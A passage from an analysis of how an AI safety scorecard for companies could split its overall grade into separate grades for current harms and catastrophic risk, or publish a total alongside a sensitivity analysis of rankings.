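Separate grades also improve incentives a little. Publishing a whistleblowing policy would no longer raise the grade for catastrophic risk. A credible control plan that raised existential safety by 2.23 points would raise that grade by 0.74 points, compared with 0.37 under a single grade.

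The table leaves out governance and information sharing, which are hard to place because they bear on both concerns. Adding them to both grades would let disclosure offset weak safeguards again, and giving them a third grade would move the scorecard closer to a full set of domain grades. The grade for current harms would also be less stable than the overall grade, because it would rest on a single domain that perhaps only three reviewers graded. The grade for catastrophic risk would average three domains, which still hides the very low scores for existential safety.

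### A total with its sensitivity analysis

A publisher that wants to keep the total can show beside it how the results change under other assumptions. The European Commission's research centre audits the Global Innovation Index by recalculating it under other assumptions and reporting an interval for each country's rank. FLI's entry for Meta in December 2025 could have read: "D (1.10), sixth of eight; between fourth and eighth under other weightings."

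This keeps the headline and the comparison over time, and it requires very little from the publisher. But readers can ignore the second half of the sentence, and journalists on a deadline probably would. The publisher also chooses the tests, and could choose ones that make its ranking look solid. Publishing exact domain scores with every edition would let outsiders run their own tests.
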